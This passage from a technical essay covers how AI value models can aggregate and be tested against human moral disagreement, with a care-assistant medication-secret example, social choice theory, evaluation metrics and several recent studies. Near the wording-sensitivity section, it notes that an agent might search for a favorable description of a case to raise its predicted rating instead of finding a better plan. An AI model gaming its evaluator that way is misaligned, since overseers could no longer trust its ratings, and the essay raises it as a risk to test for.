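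The share of people who hold a moral view differs from how confident developers should be that it is correct, even if they treat people's views as evidence. Suppose exactly one of two moral views is correct, each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognizing it, and 60 of 100 raters choose privacy. The odds in favor of privacy are then 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the developers should be almost certain that privacy is the correct choice, rather than 60% confident. If the raters all learned their views from the same source, the vote is much weaker evidence.

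The better argument for using shares is the political one that people with equal standing should have equal influence, regardless of who is right. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* points out that philosophers have studied moral uncertainty and moral disagreement largely separately, although both arise because moral questions are hard.

The distinction changes what an agent does. The Alignment Forum's entry on moral uncertainty argues that an agent's uncertainty about values works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it; otherwise, the agent behaves as if it had one fixed utility function. A well-measured 60–40 split leaves nothing to resolve, so one more opinion was worth nothing to the assistant. But an assistant that is 60% confident that privacy matters more would have a reason to look for arguments and evidence.

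### Changing the weights or ranking the theories

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) also starts from population shares, but argues that the weights should depend on the situation. In its example, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The insulin matters more only if the blockade lasts, which the robot has too little time and computing power to predict. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism to a tenth for saving the insulin, and leave it unchanged for saving the patient.

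Using a different weight for each action can make an assistant reject an action that every theory prefers. Suppose two theories start with equal weight, one based on duties and one on outcomes. The first rates calling the man's doctor 2 and calling a neighbor 1, and the second rates them 10 and 9. If the assistant can't predict what the doctor would do, and so cuts the second theory's weight for that action to a tenth of what it was, the weighted average is about 2.7 for calling the doctor and 5 for calling the neighbor. The assistant therefore calls the neighbor, although both theories prefer the doctor. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can behave like this. They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

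This defense isn't fully convincing, because the reversal depends on where each theory's zero is set. Subtracting 9.5 from both of the second theory's ratings leaves its preferences unchanged, but calling the doctor then scores higher, about 1.9 to 0.25. The robot's uncertainty is also about facts, so it could widen its forecast of the blockade without changing its moral weights.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids weights by having the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed. In its test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbor Carla's house without permission. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla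 dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected value of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4, so counting deaths favors taking it, while a rule against stealing favors waiting.

Their planner evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. It records an objection if the chosen action broke a moral theory's requirements and another action could have avoided this and had been less likely to break them. It then looks for the plan with the lowest probability of leading to an objection. Nobody has to specify how many thefts are as bad as one death. However, a strict ranking can be as extreme as any weight. If developers ranked privacy strictly above safety, the safety group's −20 would matter only when the options were equally good for privacy.

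### The welfare that preference learning can lose

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on it when raters disagree. Later work has measured how much can go wrong when developers don't use it.

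*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If the ratings in the man's case run from 0 to 1 instead of −20 to +10, persuasion averages 0.72 and secrecy 0.5. A method that picks secrecy has a ratio of 0.72/0.5 = 1.44 in this case.

The worst case depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. If β is 5, only 62% of the privacy group choose secrecy over persuasion, because they rate the two almost equally, while 97% of the safety group choose persuasion. Persuasion then wins with about 61% of all choices. If β is above about 16, nearly everyone chooses consistently and secrecy wins. Developers can use how often people waver to estimate how strongly they feel, so perfectly consistent answers give developers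 less of the information they need.

| Method | Worst-case distortion for large β |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 |
| Standard reward learning, free to choose any answer | Between about β and a multiple of β² |
| Standard reward learning, kept close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

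Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than giving each answer a single score. It can therefore handle cycles in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee still holds when developers keep the model close to the original, as they usually do. But at β = 5, even the best method that gets one comparison per person will, for some population, achieve only about 40% of the possible average utility. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Nash learning also isn't always better in a given case. If raters choose consistently, it too keeps the man's secret, because secrecy wins both of its head-to-head votes by 60–40.

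*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys further problems. A reward model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The model scores all answers with the same limited set of parameters, so fitting many other comparisons can outweigh fitting a unanimous one. Near-copies of an answer can also change the scores of unrelated answers. Giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others fixes this, but developers must first define how similar two answers are.

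Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can be enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of people in a population. Developers could then optimize for average welfare, the worst-off group, or something in between. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Several answers or one action

An assistant can often adapt to each user instead of aggregating values across users, giving one person blunt reminders and another gentle ones. Current methods usually estimate how a user differs from others along a few shared dimensions. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization could narrow what people see and reinforce what they already think.

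An assistant can also present several views. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval" for controversial questions. Developers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choose the answer with the highest approval among those that all sides approve of equally. An answer that 65% of each group considers fair would beat one that 90% of the privacy group and 40% of the safety group consider fair. Stray doesn't require that the answer leave people's opinions unchanged, because a system trained to do that might hide good arguments. If the man asks whether he is wrong to keep this from his daughter, such an answer would help him think it through.

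An assistant can't give each group the outcome it prefers when a daughter asks whether her father is taking his pills, because either she finds out or she doesn't. Adapting to the user doesn't settle what to do either, since an assistant adapted to the father would keep his secret and one adapted to the daughter might reveal it. When an action affects several people, they need a shared rule.

It is sensible to run several aggregation rules and see whether they agree. Expected value, equal variance and the best worst case all rank persuasion first, so the assistant can try it without anyone settling which rule is right. After the man refuses, the rules rank different actions first, and the choice depends on whether the safety group's −20 is four times as strong as the privacy group's +5. More ratings on the same scale won't settle that, so people with the authority to set a rule for such cases,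 such as the council of patients, relatives and clinicians, must do so.

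## Testing value models against human disagreement

Before developers connect a value model to an agent, they need to check its predictions against human judgments that weren't in its training data. The usual method is to label each test case with the majority's answer and count how often the model predicts that label. This works for questions like whether a photo contains a cat, but not for questions where people disagree because their values differ.

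Suppose the developers ask people only whether the assistant should keep his secret or tell his daughter, and 60% choose secrecy. One model predicts secrecy with 99% probability and another with 60%. Both favor the majority's answer, so they count as equally accurate. Cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to answers that people actually gave, distinguishes them. For two options it is

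−[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

where s is the share of people who chose secrecy and q is the share the model predicted. The 99% prediction scores 1.85 and the 60% prediction scores 0.67, and lower is better. Nearly all of the 1.85 comes from the people who wanted to tell the daughter, an answer to which the model gave a probability of only 1%.

No single answer can match more than 60% of people in this case. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies how to estimate this kind of accuracy ceiling from disagreement, and the bias that arises when each item has only a few raters. If people are split 60–40, the larger side makes up 76% of a panel of three on average, and 70% of a panel of five. Developers who estimated the ceiling from three raters per case would therefore expect more accuracy than any model could achieve.

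### Measures that keep the disagreement

A model's average cross-entropy depends partly on how many divided cases the test contains, because the best possible score is 0.67 on a 60–40 case and 0 on a unanimous one. Cross-entropy also penalizes errors of the same size differently. On the 60–40 case, predictions of 99% and 21% are both 39 points from the true share of 60%, but the first scores 1.85 and the second 1.03. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 papers on disagreement among raters, reports similar objections. For a value model, though, the heavier penalty for near-certainty is defensible, because an agent that receives a prediction of 99% has little reason to ask anyone.

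Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, replaced cross-entropy with measures of distance. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

Σ<sub>k</sub> |q<sub>k</sub> − s<sub>k</sub>|

where k runs over the possible answers. The 99% prediction is 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78 from the human split, and the 60% prediction is at 0.

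For ratings on a scale, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones. The privacy group (60% of people) rated keeping the secret +5, and the safety group (40%) rated it −20. A model that predicts −5 for everybody gets the average right, but its distance is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. A model that predicts +4 for 60% of people and −20 for the rest has a distance of only 0.6 points.

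Developers can also test predictions about individuals and report the result for the group that the model predicts worst. The last column below describes a model that is given each rater's group.

| Measure | Predicts 99% | Predicts 60% | Knows each rater's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Distance from the human split | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual answers predicted correctly | 60% | 60% | 100% |
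| The same, for the worst-served group | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model that predicts a 60% chance of secrecy matches the population exactly. But when it has to predict one person's answer, its best prediction is always secrecy, which is wrong for everyone in the safety group.

Calibration is a useful check across many cases, but a perfectly calibrated model may still be unable to tell divided cases from unanimous ones. The distance measures would detect this failure.

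None of these measures shows whether people think the model represents their view fairly. To find out, developers have to show the model's verdict to people on each side, ask them whether it does, and report the approval of the less satisfied side. Stray proposes a similar approach for political answers.

Measuring a gap between groups also doesn't show whether the gap is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps without specifying what would count as fair. If a model correctly predicts 75% of patients' answers and 65% of relatives', its developers still have to decide whether relatives are entitled to equally good predictions when the decision concerns a patient's secret.

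### Removing raters' own inconsistency

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and a model shouldn't lose points for failing to predict this. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) corrects for it by estimating each rater's "primary label", the answer the rater would give most often if asked the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers.

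The method starts with people who answered a question twice. If p is the probability that an answer differs from the rater's primary label, the share r of people whose two answers differ is

r = 2p − 2p²  so  p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

because exactly one of the two answers must be a departure from the primary label. For a question with two options, the next step is

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

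If 57% of people choose secrecy and 24% of those who answer twice change their answer, p is about 0.14 and the corrected share is 60%. A 24% rate is realistic, since Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Few datasets repeat every question, so Gordon and colleagues group cases with similar levels of disagreement and estimate one p for each group. If a dataset has no repeated questions, they fit the kind of model used to recommend films, use it to predict each rater's answers, and treat its errors as departures from the primary label. They then draw at least ten corrected answers for each case and score the system against all of them.

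Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a popular test for detecting toxic comments. The best systems had scored 0.95 on the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. They calculated that even a system that always gave the majority's answer would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. The correction made little difference on tasks like recognizing objects in photos. Developers can estimate this ceiling from about 1,000 cases, which lets them find out how contested a task is before paying for a full dataset.

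The correction can also remove real minorities. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else and p is 0.14, the formula gives the minority a negative share, which the method sets to zero. Estimating p separately for cases with little disagreement makes this less likely. The method also treats every changed answer as noise, even when someone has thought harder about medical secrets since the first survey.

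### Predicting individuals on borderline cases

Many safety tests consist mainly of requests that are obviously harmful or obviously harmless. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a test that covers the whole range and concentrates on the middle. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and selected 150. One is a question about which objects people most often use in self-harm, according to academic literature. A hundred people in the US rated all 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather as the example of a 0 and one about trafficking children as the example of a 100.

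The researchers then tested how well models predicted each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Some models first saw ratings of the other 100 prompts, either that person's own or the average across everyone.

| Method | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown the person's own ratings | 20 |
| GPT-4.1, shown a written profile of the person's values | 23 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average ratings | 25 |
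| GPT-4.1, shown no ratings | 26 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier), probability of harm | 36 |
| Random ratings | 39 |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no verdict | 40 |

Average ratings hardly helped, while the person's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. A newer model, GPT-5, did no better than GPT-4.1 with the same examples. The written profiles gave less than half the improvement the ratings did, which is disappointing given that Sorensen's profiles kept over 70% of the predictive information in raters' past judgments. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts did worse than random ratings because a 0 or a 100 is far from any rating in the middle.

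Knowing a rater's background also helped little. Features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Saakyan and colleagues likewise found that most variation lies within groups. A care assistant would therefore benefit from the man's own past judgments, but it is unlikely to have 100 of them. We also don't know how much people's ratings would change if they rated the same prompts again, so we can't tell how far a model could improve on 20 points.

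### Overconfidence after majority voting

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether models learn false certainty when each post's labels are merged into one. They used 20,148 social media posts that three raters had each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts, often only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of the rater pairs who split this way, both raters highlighted mostly the same words as their reason. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for hate.

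The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small and now old language model, and scored all of them against the majority's label.

| Training data | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Share of raters who chose each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each rater's labels, with the predictions averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

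Muhumuza and colleagues conclude from the gap in accuracy that better training can't recover what majority voting discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels. But some of this gap would appear even with a perfect model. If people were truly split 60–40 on every post and the model always predicted the larger side, it would match three raters 77% of the time when they all agreed, and match the majority 60% of the time when they split two to one. The gap would be 17 points even though every post was equally contested.

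The confidence figures are better evidence. On the disputed posts that raters called either hateful or offensive, the model trained on majority labels was right about 60% of the time, but its confidence averaged 71% when it was wrong. The model trained on each rater's labels was slightly less accurate but much less confident in its errors. Developers who looked only at accuracy would reject this second model, although its lower confidence when wrong would be more useful to an agent that has to decide when to ask someone.

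### Several acceptable answers

Every test so far has assumed that a rater has one answer, but in *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many answers as they liked. For example, a person could accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. Twenty Malaysians took part. Each of the 107 prompts went to three of them, who marked each of its three chatbot answers as acceptable or not.

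On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three raters supported them. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others and misrepresent how much support the answers had. Answers in the first position won on 57 prompts and those in the third position on only 14, but they had majority support on similar numbers of prompts, 79 and 73.

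Chua and colleagues interpret the discarded answers as valid from different cultural or practical points of view, but the 79% figure doesn't establish this. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The raters' written justifications are better evidence that different outlooks were involved, but they come from only 20 people.

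Asking people which actions are acceptable can reveal options that both sides accept but a forced choice hides. If people accept any action they rate above zero, 60% accept keeping the man's secret, 40% accept telling his daughter, and everyone accepts persuading him to tell her himself. Yet nobody picks persuasion when they have to name one favorite. Tests of value models should therefore include questions about acceptability, and developers should score models on whether they identify the options that both sides can accept.

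### Competitions on predicting disagreement

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams test their systems on the same data. The third edition, which Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025, covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of raters' answers, and most of the stronger teams also predicted each rater's answer.

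The overall winner gave a language model as many of a rater's past answers as possible and had it predict that rater's next one. On sarcasm, its average error was 16% of the length of the rating scale, compared with 24% for always predicting the most common answer. On irony, it got 29% of individual answers wrong, compared with 32% for the same baseline. No other team beat the baseline on irony by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters in the irony data, 506, made individual raters hard to predict.

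The three best teams all estimated the distribution of answers by combining their predictions for individuals. The winner's predictions improved a lot with raters' past answers but hardly at all with their demographics. On the two datasets in which raters had explained their labels, the leading systems did better when they used the explanations, which is another reason to collect them. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a stranger's answers, such as those of a patient the care assistant is visiting for the first time.

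EXIST 2026, a newer competition on detecting sexism in memes and short videos, attracted 122 teams. It scores systems separately on single verdicts and on how well their probabilities match the raters' answers. On the leaderboard that scores probabilities for whether a video is sexist, the top system got 0.54 on the official measure, compared with 2.85 for the human answers themselves. The ranking depends on the measure, since the top system's cross-entropy was 1.23, worse than the third-place system's 0.78.

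### Rewording and consistency

A value model's prediction should stay about the same when only the wording of a case changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in several ways without changing the central conflict. Four other models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody was at fault.

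Changing or adding a trivial detail, or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since models' verdicts changed 4–13% of the time when the post stayed the same. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because readers often allow for a narrator having left something out. Adding a remark that other people blamed the narrator made the models more likely to do so too. Adding a line in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong often had the same effect.

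The instructions had the largest effect. When the researchers moved the instructions or asked for an explanation before the verdict, models reached the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. This figure may overstate the problem for ordinary posts, because the sample included equal numbers of each type of case, and verdicts were least stable in cases where nobody was at fault. But changing the instructions adds no information about who was at fault, so these differences are harder to excuse than the effects of point of view.

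Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that rewording a case was more likely to change a model's verdict if the verdict already varied when they repeated the same question. An agent could therefore query the value model several times, which takes little compute, and treat variation in the answers as a warning that the verdict may depend on the wording.

In *Incoherent by Design* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested whether models could apply one ethical theory consistently. They wrote three questions about each scenario for each of three theories, translated the models' answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. This is weaker evidence about current models because the three models tested were small (7 to 20 billion parameters) and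 the questions introduced slightly different moral tensions, which could justify different answers. The translation into logic, done by AI agents and people, could also have created contradictions.

Sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for a value model because the agent that consults it also writes the description of the case. "He told me something in confidence" and "he is hiding a serious risk from his family" could both describe the man accurately. An agent that searches for a plan with a high predicted rating could find a favorable description instead of a better plan. The developers should describe the case from the man's point of view, his daughter's and a nurse's, and check that the predicted share stays close to 60% for all three.

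### What agreement with people leaves out

A model can have consistent preferences and still take a side it shouldn't. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 with a panel of 23 experts on how AI should behave in teaching. The model's preferences among 144 scenarios were almost perfectly consistent. If it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 99.78% of the cases tested. It largely matched the experts where they agreed with each other. Where they were split, it still took a definite position, for example in favor of responding to students' emotions.

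Matching people's judgments doesn't make a model correct. A model that perfectly predicts a prejudiced panel's judgments gets a perfect score on every measure of prediction. Raters may also lack the knowledge that a question requires. Relatives who don't know what happens when someone stops taking heart medicine are poor judges of how serious the man's secret is. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which untrained raters did no better than chance at distinguishing text by GPT-3, an early language model, from human writing, and they warn that experts can be outnumbered in a majority vote.

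Experts would be a better standard on the facts, but they disagree about values too. Autenrieth's panel reached consensus on 29 of 48 principles and on none of the four about emotions and aesthetic experience. After the experts saw the group's earlier answers and concrete examples in a further round, only two more principles reached consensus, and 88% of individual ratings stayed the same. When Autenrieth asked them about emotional support, about 6% wanted the AI to provide it directly, 47% wanted it to recognize stress and refer the student to a person, and 47% thought either could be right, depending on the context. The panel was small, but its results suggest that choosing better raters won't produce a single correct answer to score models against.

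Developers can at least measure how much their standard depends on respondents not knowing the relevant facts. They could survey one group about the man's case as before and another after a pharmacist has explained the risk. If 60% of the first group but only 45% of the second chose secrecy, a model that predicted 60% would have learned to reproduce answers that depend on misunderstanding the risk.

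### Testing the decisions

A value model that predicts well can still lead to bad actions. Gordon and colleagues point out that even if a system reproduces the distribution of opinion exactly, a website still has to remove a comment or leave it up. Likewise, the care assistant would choose badly if it knew exactly how opinion was split and simply followed the larger group.

The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people put privacy first, which is 20 points too high. The assistant still tries to persuade the man, so the error does no harm. After he refuses, an error of 8 points is enough to change the decision. At 68%, keeping the secret appears slightly better than telling his daughter, so the assistant chooses an action worth −5 instead of −2.

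Developers should therefore measure

loss = V(best available action) − V(chosen action)

where V comes from people whose answers the developers didn't use in training. Averaging those people's ratings already involves an aggregation rule, so developers should report the loss for each group as well.

In a full test, developers would give the same cases to four versions of an agent: one with the value model, one without it, one that follows a written rule and one that always asks a person. Patients, relatives and clinicians who know the facts would then rate what each version did, without knowing which version it was. The developers would also count how often each version asked for help and how often it did something irreversible.

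No published study appears to have run this whole test, though several have run parts of it. Experiments in the MACHIAVELLI games measured the trade-off between points and violations, but they scored agents with fixed labels instead of asking the people an action would affect. CoVal's scores predicted the crowd's rankings better than individuals' choices, but people were comparing text answers, and no agent acted on the scores. The jury learning study examined decisions, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reports that the moderators chose juries more diverse than the full pool of raters. But the decisions that these juries changed weren't necessarily better, and the result didn't affect anyone in that comparison.

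The care assistant's developers could first run the test without a robot or a real patient. They could write a few hundred cases with several possible actions each, let the different versions of the agent choose, and have people who took no part in the original survey rate the choices. Some cases should let the agent ask a question before acting, because otherwise the test wouldn't measure the benefit of a model that can detect when its predictions are unreliable.
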